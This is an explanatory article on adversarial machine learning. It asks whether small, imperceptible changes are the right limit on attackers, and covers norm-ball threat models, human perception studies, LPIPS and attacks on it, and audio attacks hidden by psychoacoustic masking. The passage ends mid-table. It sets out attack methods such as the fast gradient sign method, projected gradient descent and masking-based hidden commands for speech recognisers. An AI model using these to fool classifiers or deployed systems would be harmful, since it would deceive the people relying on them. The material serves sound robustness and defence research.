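# Is human perceptibility the right limit on attackers in AI safety threat models?

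## Adversarial examples and the rule that changes must be small

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "car" or "ostrich". In a typical experiment, a researcher takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and makes a change too small for a person to see, and the classifier mislabels the altered copy.

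Researchers made small changes a rule, under which an attack counts only if the altered picture stays within a fixed mathematical distance of the original, and a defence succeeds if no picture within that distance produces an error. The usual security reason for the rule is that attackers have to avoid notice. Researchers disagree about whether real attackers have to, and whether the distance tracks what people notice. The dispute now extends to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers studying these models almost always let the attacker submit any text.

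### Threat models, perturbations and starting points

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender must prevent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would show that the defence had failed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly organises its official taxonomy of attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

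An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. A virus writer, for example, wants a detector to label a malicious file as harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless file as malicious. Papers on adversarial images commonly assume that the attacker knows the model's full design and all its internal parameters, which is the assumption most generous to the attacker. Security engineers have long favoured that assumption, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails once the design leaks.

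The small-change rule limits what the attacker can do, and some such limit is necessary. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence against adversarial examples cannot cover an attacker who flips bits in the network's stored parameters, or one who alters a picture so heavily that its meaning changes. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a threat model as a function that takes an image and returns the set of images the attacker may put in its place. With no limit, that set contains every image, and fooling a classifier becomes trivial.

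The starting point, x, is the unaltered input, and y is its correct label. The perturbation, δ (delta), is the attacker's change to x, so the classifier receives x + δ. The classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a perturbation raises some and lowers others. The term "starting point" comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, who use it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) to ask where x came from and whether the attacker had any choice in it. They also point out that an adversarial example can be defined as an input supplied by an attacker, without requiring that the change be small.

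### How small changes became a security rule

Attacks on learned filters are older than the rule that changes must be small. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could defeat a simple email filter with a few well-chosen edits, such as misspelling telltale words or adding innocent ones. The spammer made few edits so that the message stayed readable. Biggio and Roli's group later attacked more complex classifiers by limiting the total change and searching within that limit for the altered input that the classifier would most confidently accept as legitimate.

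*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began, by Biggio and Roli's account, as an attempt to see which features of a picture a neural network had learned to use. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest change that would flip the label, and they expected it to be visible, such as a different background or a reshaped object. Their procedure minimised the length of the perturbation while requiring the network to output a chosen wrong label and every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

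The changes were almost invisible. With an average distortion of about 0.0065, they made AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, label all of a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". Random noise has far less effect. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 produced images that a person could hardly read, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

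Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises a value by a small amount ε (epsilon) wherever the weight is positive and lowers it by ε wherever the weight is negative. Each change raises the total, so with n input values and weights of average size m, the total grows by ε × m × n. A photograph has so many input values that the total changes a lot even though none of them moves by more than ε.

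They argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model for the same trick to work. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient of the model's loss, which shows for each input value whether raising it would make the error worse:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

They named this the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one pass of calculation. They argued that a sensible classifier should not give different labels to two inputs that differ by less than the storage format can record. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the full range.

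Gilmer and colleagues, a group that includes Goodfellow, later wrote that the 2014 paper was meant to pose a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow continued to defend this kind of research as basic science. By the time Gilmer and colleagues wrote, other researchers had linked the problem to security. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) set out a taxonomy of attackers and gave the example of a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign. Its attack on a digit classifier produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 97% of the time while changing 4% of the input values on average.

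Two years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described resistance to every change within a set limit as "a concrete security guarantee". *Auto-ART* (2026) credits them with setting the benchmark for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under that benchmark, no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that followed the same kind of rule, but disputed that it had a security rationale. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on this kind of rule.

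Researchers in the field still use the leaderboard as a reference. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 186 defended models from it, covering four such limits. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attacks limited to 8/255. After more than a decade of work, the best model therefore still mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attack, and Rando and colleagues call the problem largely unsolved.

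### The formal rule and its three norms

For a starting point x with correct label y, the attacker's task is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the model's loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation, and ε is the limit on that size. The inputs within this limit form the norm ball around x. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that would cause an error. In this version, the limit is fixed beforehand and the attacker looks for the perturbation within it that makes the loss largest.

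Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender into the same formula. Training should find the model parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible, averaged over pictures from the data:

minimise, over the parameters, the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In practice, this means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. Computing the inner maximum exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent. This method changes the picture slightly to raise the loss, moves it back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after the attack. The measured share is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst attack in the ball, because a better attack might find an error that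 this one missed.

Whether a change counts as small depends on how one measures the size of δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three widely used norms. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values changed.

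Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, an attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on the stored scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them. The L2 size of the perturbation is greatest when every value changes by the full 8. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that maximum is √150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2.

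An attacker could turn a 7 by 7 square of black pixels white and change the image by nearly the same L2 distance. That changes 147 values by 1 each, and √147 is about 12.1.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| A black 7 × 7 square turns white | 49 | 12.1 | 1 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |

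An L2 limit of 12.2 allows all three changes. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows only the change that covers the whole picture, and an L0 limit of 50 pixels allows only the other two. The choice of norm therefore determines which attacks count.

Image size also affects how much total change a limit allows. The same L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits an L2 change of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. Croce and colleagues set their L2 limit for those pictures at 0.5, less than a third of that. They halve the L-infinity limit to 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

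### The two jobs of smallness

Keeping the change small hides the attack from people and guarantees that the correct answer has not changed. Szegedy and colleagues relied on both effects when they described their perturbations as imperceptible and expected a good network to withstand them because a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image".

In a conflict between an attacker and the people defending a system, hiding matters when a person or an automated check sees the input or the output and could stop the attack.

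The guarantee about the correct answer matters even if nobody is attacking, because a test of a classifier has to establish that the classifier was wrong. If someone repaints a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, "dog" is the right label and a classifier that gives it has made no error. Rando and colleagues give this as the reason the field settled on norm limits for images. The guarantee also makes grading easier. If every picture in the ball keeps the label of its starting point, a computer can grade millions of altered pictures without a person looking at them. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as copying labels from nearby points.

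The same 2014 paper shows that a limit on changes can preserve the correct answer without hiding the attack. The attack on photographs used an ε of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The attack on handwritten digits used 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, which is plain to see. The justification was that each pixel in these images amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty, which is an argument about the correct answer rather than concealment. According to Jordan and colleagues, later work on digits commonly allows 0.3, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

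Researchers have justified the limit of 8/255 in two ways. Mądry and colleagues wrote that, for images, they choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. Croce and colleagues, who use the same limit on their leaderboard, explain that researchers chose such thresholds so that the true label would stay the same.

### The argument for the rule

To treat the rule as a description of attackers, and not only as a test of classifiers, one needs an argument that papers often leave unstated. It has four premises:

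1. A small distance means a change that people do not notice.
2. Attackers need to go unnoticed.
3. Small changes, and only small changes, keep the correct answer.
4. The attacker starts from an input that someone else has chosen.

If all four hold, a model that makes no errors inside the norm balls around ordinary inputs is safe from the attackers who matter.

Premise 1 connects the mathematics to human perception. Carlini and Wagner adopted it from earlier work as a reasonable approximation, while granting that no distance measure matches human judgement perfectly. Jordan and colleagues report that L-infinity limits are the most common stand-in for perception in this literature. For the ball to cover every hidden attack, pictures must be close if and only if they look alike.

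Premise 2 is about why the attacker would need to be subtle. In the stop-sign case, the argument would be that a driver or a road crew would notice an obviously defaced sign and do something about it. Measurements of eyesight can't settle this claim, because it is about attackers and their circumstances. Gilmer and colleagues made it the main target of their 2018 critique.

The formula depends on premise 3 because it checks the model's label for the altered picture, x + δ, against y, the label of the unaltered one. If small changes keep the correct answer, every successful attack inside the ball is a real error. The further claim that only small changes keep it is the defender's justification for ignoring everything outside the ball. If some larger change also kept the correct answer, a wrong label for that picture would be just as much an error, but the rule would not count it.

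The formula builds in Premise 4 by averaging over inputs x drawn from existing data. The attacker may alter each x but may not exchange it for another. If attackers could compose an input from nothing, there would be no original from which to measure distance. If they could choose among existing inputs, they could find a picture that the model already gets wrong and submit it unchanged.

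## Whether distance between images matches what people notice

To test premise 1, researchers have checked with volunteers whether pictures inside the norm ball look like the original and pictures outside it look different. No norm exactly separates pictures that look the same from those that look different, but a tight enough limit does make changes to ordinary photographs hard to see.

### Lookalikes outside the ball, visible changes inside it

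If a 224 by 224 pixel picture with a black left half and a white right half is shifted one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would see the difference. But one column of 224 pixels turns from white to black, and each of its 672 colour values changes by the full range. The L-infinity distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √672 ≈ 25.9. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 12.2 on a picture of this size, which is less than half as much.

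Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two examples from earlier attacks that slightly shifted and rotated thumbnails. A network classified the altered image of a dog as a cat and the altered image of a horse as a truck. The L2 distance between the original and altered images was at least 15.8 in both cases, over thirty times the limit that Croce and colleagues set for images of the same size. Defences built to resist changes within a norm ball fail against these attacks.

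Sharif and colleagues tested whether a picture can be close to the original in measured distance and still look different to people. They asked 399 people online to label digits and small photographs with one of ten categories. Some saw unaltered pictures, others saw adversarial examples designed only to fool a network, and a separate group saw pictures designed to mislead people as well, at about the same distance from the originals. A team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor while checking how the network classified them. An algorithm made the misleading photographs by searching at a fixed distance for versions that had little structure in common with the original.

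| Distance from the original | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, designed to fool the network | Correct labels, designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

If people see a different digit, the two pictures do not look alike, however few pixels separate them. (Such a change can also alter the correct label, which is a problem for premise 3.)

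The digit result counts against a limit used in practice, because Papernot and colleagues' attack also changed about 4% of the values. The limits for photographs were looser than usual. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common limit, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Someone defending the claim could therefore keep half of it by shrinking the ball until everything inside looks the same, but that would leave even more lookalikes outside.

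### A test that covers every norm

Perhaps the fault lies with the three usual norms and another would do better. They belong to a family in which a number p sets how heavily the largest changes count:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the L2 norm, and as p grows without limit it becomes the L-infinity norm.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any pixel p-norm matches what people notice, in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks with a norm on pixels, and half of those did so because other papers had. They tested a generous version of premise 1, in which a single value of p must work for every picture but each picture may have its own threshold. A typical person sees no difference from the original below that threshold and sees one above it. Psychologists call the smallest change that a person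 reports noticing the just-noticeable difference.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, saw a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of the right arrow key made a change to the picture one step stronger, and each press of the left arrow key undid a step. Participants submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original, which they could see again by going back to the start.

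Each photograph could change in ten directions. Two came from standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The other eight raised dark colour values and lowered light ones by one level per step, up to 128 levels. Some changed a single colour value, some changed rectangles, scattered dots or patches around the animal's eyes, and some changed the whole picture.

The researchers added four trials to catch people who were clicking through without looking. In these trials, the picture stayed clean until the twentieth step and then turned very noisy. The researchers kept only participants who stopped within two steps of that point all four times, which left 42 of 68.

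Neither the L-infinity norm nor the L2 norm matched what people noticed. The L-infinity norm treats a small rectangle and a large one as equally distant from the original image if they are changed by the same strength. On the cat image, however, the median strength at which people noticed the change was 35 levels for a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 levels for a square of 101 by 101. On the macaw image, people noticed the projected gradient descent attack at a median L2 distance of about 1,049, but noticed a change to every colour value only at about 4,402.

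The test that rules out every p at once relies on some simple algebra. If a change moves s colour values by a levels each, its size is

(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

Two changes with the same s and the same a are therefore equally large in every norm. If any norm tracked perception, people would notice both at the same strength. On the cat image, people noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median strength of 62 levels, but noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. No choice of p can account for this difference, because a norm treats the pixels around the eyes, where people look, the same as any others.

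Colour produced a similar gap. On the panda, changing only the red value in 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at a median of 57.5, but changing all three colour values in 96 scattered pixels, which also alters 288 values, became noticeable at a median of 31. Also on the panda, a change to the whole picture became noticeable at a median of 9.5, compared with 6 for the same change to a central square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge made the change easier to notice.

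They also looked for the norm that best matched what people notice, by checking which measure varied least across the pictures people had submitted as just noticeably different. The 3-norm matched best, and it also did better than structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures. But even the 3-norm varied considerably from one kind of change to another.

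Sen and colleagues admit that they don't know the right measure, because modelling human vision is still an open problem. Sound is easier, because engineers have usable models of hearing. They also admit that their participants saw the original first, whereas a real inspector may never see it. The study used three photographs and 42 people, so its exact thresholds deserve little weight. The refutation doesn't depend on them, because one solid counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all pictures.

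### Why one norm can still score well

A laboratory study from the same year seems more favourable to the L2 norm. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, made 360 adversarial images by running six attacks at five strengths on twelve photographs. Eighteen viewers saw each image beside its original and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The correlation between the ratings and L2 distance was 0.914. For L-infinity, the most commonly used norm, it was 0.517, the lowest of the eighteen measures the researchers tested. The highest was 0.977, for an image-quality measure called MAD.

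The two studies are compatible. Fezza and colleagues deliberately covered the full range of damage, from invisible changes to ruined images, and a measure scores well on such a set if it ranks heavy damage above light damage. All six attacks used the network's gradients, so the set contained nothing like a patch of changes around an animal's eyes. Sen and colleagues compared very different changes at the threshold of visibility, where a security rule has to set its limit. The L2 norm measures fairly well how badly a given sort of noise has damaged a picture, but it predicts poorly whether someone will notice an arbitrary change.

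### What people see at the usual limits

A rule can be wrong in general and still work at the settings researchers use. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested this on ImageNet photographs. Mechanical Turk workers saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another picture for a second, and had to say whether the two pictures were the same. Most pairs were an original and an adversarial version of it, but some were identical. Workers called 4.1% of the identical pairs different, which gives a false-alarm rate to compare the other results with.

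| L-infinity limit | Pairs judged different | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |

Attack success here is the share of attacks that fooled a classifier trained on the same kind of attack. At 2/255, people reported a difference only slightly more often than they did when there was none, yet almost a third of the attacks worked. At 4/255, the limit that Croce and colleagues use for ImageNet, people still missed the change in about nine pairs in ten. Premise 1 is roughly right for this viewer at these settings.

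At a limit of 8/255, people judged 39% of the image pairs different, more than three times the share at 4/255. Doubling the limit also raised the attack's success rate by about eleven percentage points. The 8/255 limit is standard for CIFAR-10 thumbnails, which this experiment did not include, so the 39% does not carry over directly to them. The result does show that 8/255 does not correspond to a fixed level of visibility.

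Other attacks that were equally visible differed widely in how often they succeeded. People noticed an attack that recolours the whole picture in 42% of pairs, at a setting where it succeeded only 30.8% of the time. An L2 attack that people noticed in 12% of pairs succeeded 59% of the time. A defender who hardens a model only against L-infinity changes therefore overlooks an attack that is stronger and about as hard to see.

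### Distances learned by neural networks

Laidlaw and colleagues ran their experiment to check a replacement for the norms. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares pictures by the responses they produce inside a neural network. Both pictures go through a network that can recognise objects, such as AlexNet. At several layers, the method records how strongly each of the network's feature detectors responds at each position, rescales the responses so that no position or layer dominates, and joins them into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their lists:

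d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS also weights the features to fit a collection of human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out. Across their attacks and settings, the average LPIPS distance still correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people judged different. Even an untrained network with random parameters did better than the L2 norm.

They then put LPIPS in place of the norm in Mądry and colleagues' training formula, so that the classifier learns from the worst picture within a set LPIPS distance instead of the worst within a norm ball. They call this perceptual adversarial training. To find those pictures they wrote new attacks, the strongest of which maximises the model's error minus a penalty:

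L(x′, y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero while the altered image x′ is within ε of the original and grows with distance beyond that. If the result is outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and runs again.

They tested the trained classifiers on a hundred classes from ImageNet. The third column below shows the share of pictures that were still classified correctly under all five of the older kinds of attack: L-infinity, L2, recolouring, small spatial distortions and changes to JPEG compression.

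| Training | Correct, unaltered | Correct under all five older attacks | Correct under the LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The classifier trained with LPIPS withstood the five older attacks far better than its rivals did, even though none of those attacks were used in its training. This is good evidence that LPIPS covers more of the changes people overlook than any single norm does. However, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was more than sixteen points lower than with ordinary training.

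The last column shows that the defence almost completely failed against an attack that was also limited by LPIPS. The classifier had trained with LPIPS computed from its own responses, whereas the attack used LPIPS computed from AlexNet. But a second classifier, trained with the AlexNet version, did no better, at 1.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible, but in their own experiment people judged 27% of its pairs different at the setting used here. At the same LPIPS limit, a gentler attack of theirs was visible in only 9% of pairs. LPIPS distance therefore did not reliably match visibility, particularly when an attack pushed hard against the limit.

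A measure made from a neural network can be expected to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, since they fool neural networks. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three pictures, each an original and two damaged copies, for which everyone had agreed on which copy looked closer to the original. They altered the closer copy slightly until the measure ranked it as the more distant one. Changes of less than 4 levels in 255 reversed the ranking given by the AlexNet version of LPIPS in 78% of the cases where it had agreed with people. Changing a single pixel reversed the ranking in 82%.

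The plain L2 norm's judgments were harder to reverse, at 24% and 43%, but they had agreed with people's less often to begin with. Ghildyal and Liu judged by their own inspection that the changes were invisible. Their attack also only makes the measure rate images that look alike as far apart. The opposite error, rating a visibly different picture as close, is more dangerous for a defender, and the 27% in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is a hint that this happens too.

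Researchers were still relying on these measures in 2025. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) describes LPIPS as a widely used stand-in for human judgement and gives a rule of thumb that two pictures look similar below 0.2, while the difference can be obvious above 0.3. *DASH* (2025) presents a method for building effective and stealthy attacks and reports both LPIPS and SSIM. Among four versions of its attack on CIFAR-10, the one with the smallest LPIPS distance had the worst SSIM score, so the choice of measure changes which version appears stealthiest.

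Researchers are trying to make perceptual measures harder to fool. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that attacks fool both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer measure that agrees especially well with human preferences. It proposes a measure built from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. LipSim, an earlier remedy, uses a network whose output can change no more than its input does. This guarantees a limit on how far an attack can move the output, but the limit depends on the size of the change to the input, which is again measured with a norm on pixels.

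One way around the problem is to have people judge similarity directly. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used a search that generates a batch of altered pictures, keeps the best few and generates the next batch from them. A person, rather than a formula, picked the pictures that looked closest to the original. About ten rounds of questions were enough to find a picture that the classifier got wrong, even for networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. The approach suits an attacker who has one target and time for the questions, but it is of little use for grading millions of pictures, which is one of the main reasons to use norms.

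### Which viewer, and how long a look

Whether people notice a change depends on the viewing conditions, which differed widely between these experiments. Fezza and colleagues' viewers had the original next to the altered picture and knew which was which. Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers had to remember a picture they had seen for one second. Sharif and colleagues' viewers never saw the original. A slight warm tint over a whole photograph would be obvious to the first group, but the last group would take it for evening light.

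Like that last group, people who guard real systems mostly have no original to compare, so they look for something odd rather than for a difference. To learn whether airport staff would spot someone in a disguise meant to fool cameras, Sharif and colleagues suggest testing whether observers can tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. The just-noticeable difference doesn't measure this. It is a stricter standard than such observers can apply, so a rule based on it leaves out attacks that would pass unnoticed in practice.

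Viewing time also matters. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the pictures roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough to see on the screen, but a person with unlimited time would still have given the original label. When people saw the pictures only briefly, the perturbations influenced their answers.

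Noise might just make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues included two controls. In one, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. In the other, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Elsayed and colleagues also object to defining adversarial examples as imperceptible. Nobody could make one for people under that definition, because changing what a person calls a picture means changing what they perceive.

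Researchers disagree about whether people and networks share such errors. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often work out which wrong label a machine has given. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and pictures, and fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of pictures and answers. Most of the changes to the images were plainly visible, so this dispute has little bearing on whether people can be affected by changes they don't notice.

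*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels in 255, with no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one version towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. When asked which looked more like a cat, people picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. When asked which looked more like a truck, they leaned towards the other version, so they were not just picking the clearer or the noisier picture.

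The effect was reliable even at 2 levels, but it was tiny. People chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, people hardly ever reported a difference when changes were limited to 2 levels, so a change can escape notice and still slightly influence the viewer. The change does not make the viewer misread the picture, though. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what was in them, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

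## Psychoacoustic masking: hiding a change beneath louder sound

Sound is a fairer test than pictures of premise 1, that a small distance means an unnoticed change. For decades, audio engineers have used a model of hearing to decide how much of a recording they can discard. When researchers who attack speech recognition used this model instead of the norm, their changes became harder to notice, even when they were louder than before.

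### How one sound hides another

Even in a silent room, people cannot hear a sound below a certain level. This level, the absolute threshold of hearing, depends on the sound's frequency, which people hear as pitch. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use this approximation for a tone of f kilohertz:

A(f) = 3.64 × f^(−0.8) − 6.5 × e^(−0.6 × (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 × f⁴

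The result is in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a tenfold increase in power, and 0 dB is close to the faintest tone that people with good hearing can detect. The formula puts the threshold at 23 dB for a low tone of 100 Hz and at 51 dB for a very high tone of 15,000 Hz. Near 3,300 Hz, where hearing is sharpest, it is −5 dB.

A loud sound raises the hearing threshold for other sounds. While it plays, it hides quieter sounds of similar frequency, which is called simultaneous masking. It also hides quieter sounds very briefly before it starts and for a fraction of a second after it stops, which is called temporal masking.

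MP3 compression relies on masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes how an encoder cuts a recording into windows of 576 samples, about 13 milliseconds each at CD quality. For each window, the encoder calculates a masking threshold, which is how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would hear it. The threshold is in effect a predicted just-noticeable difference, and the encoder saves space by dropping detail that falls below it.

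To calculate the threshold, Qin and colleagues first find the maskers, which are the peaks in a window's spectrum that stand above the absolute threshold. Each masker j produces a threshold Tⱼ that is highest at the masker's own frequency and falls away on both sides. They convert these thresholds and the absolute threshold from decibels to power, add them up and convert the sum back:

θ(f) = 10 × log₁₀ [ 10^(A(f)/10) + Σⱼ 10^(Tⱼ(f)/10) ]

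Schönherr and colleagues illustrate masking with a single 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz. The formulas of Qin and colleagues put the masking threshold at that frequency 8.4 dB below the tone's level. On the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands, the threshold then drops by 27 dB per band towards lower frequencies but by only 19.6 dB per band towards higher ones, so a loud tone hides higher sounds better than lower ones.

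| Frequency | Threshold in silence | Threshold while the 60 dB tone plays |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 4 dB | 24 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,050 Hz | 3 dB | 45 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 3 dB | 32 dB |
| 3,000 Hz | −5 dB | −5 dB |

If an attacker adds a 40 dB tone at 1,050 Hz, it stays below the threshold and nobody should hear it. A 10 dB tone at 3,000 Hz has a thousandth of the power, but it is 15 dB above the threshold, so a listener in a quiet room should hear it. The inaudible change is about 32 times larger than the audible one in both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

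### Putting the threshold in place of the norm

In 2018 Carlini and Wagner published an attack that could make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose. They limited the change with the L-infinity norm, as researchers did for pictures. Qin and colleagues replaced that limit with a penalty based on masking:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + α × average over f of max(0, p(f) − θ(f))

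Here x is the recording, δ the change, and t the sentence the attacker wants the system to transcribe. The loss L is small when the system outputs t. The level of the change at frequency f is p(f), and θ(f) is the masking threshold of the original recording. The penalty counts only the decibels above the threshold, and has the same shape as the one Laidlaw and colleagues later used for LPIPS distance.

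The search first uses an ordinary L-infinity limit to find a fairly small change that works. It then drops the limit and constrains the change only with the masking penalty, whose weight α rises while the attack works and falls when it fails. The final change may therefore be large by any norm, as long as the recording masks it.

Schönherr and colleagues used the thresholds differently, scaling down the change at every step of their search at frequencies where the threshold left little room. They also let the attack exceed the threshold by up to a set number of decibels. Stricter limits made the attack less accurate, as measured by word error rate. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the target sentence, so it can exceed 100%. After 500 steps on recorded speech, it was 2% without thresholds, 36% with an allowance of 20 dB and 138% with no allowance.

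A longer search, of up to 5,000 steps, made up for much of this. The attack produced the exact target sentence in 98 of 100 trials on speech with an allowance of 40 dB, and in 91 of 100 trials on music with no allowance. The attacked system was Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that companies also use in commercial products. The attackers knew its full design and fed it the sound files directly.

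### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings. The listeners got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% wrong in the altered versions, and nobody made out a hidden command. In a second test, 27 people rated the sound quality of the original and several altered versions. They usually rated the original highest, so they could often hear the alteration. They rated the attacks that used masking above the attack that did not.

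The attack by Qin and colleagues made Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings perfectly. To test what people noticed, the researchers recruited 80 listeners online, told them to wear headphones, and dropped three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each listener answered one of three questions.

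| Question | Unaltered recording | Attack with L-infinity limit | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise in this recording? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
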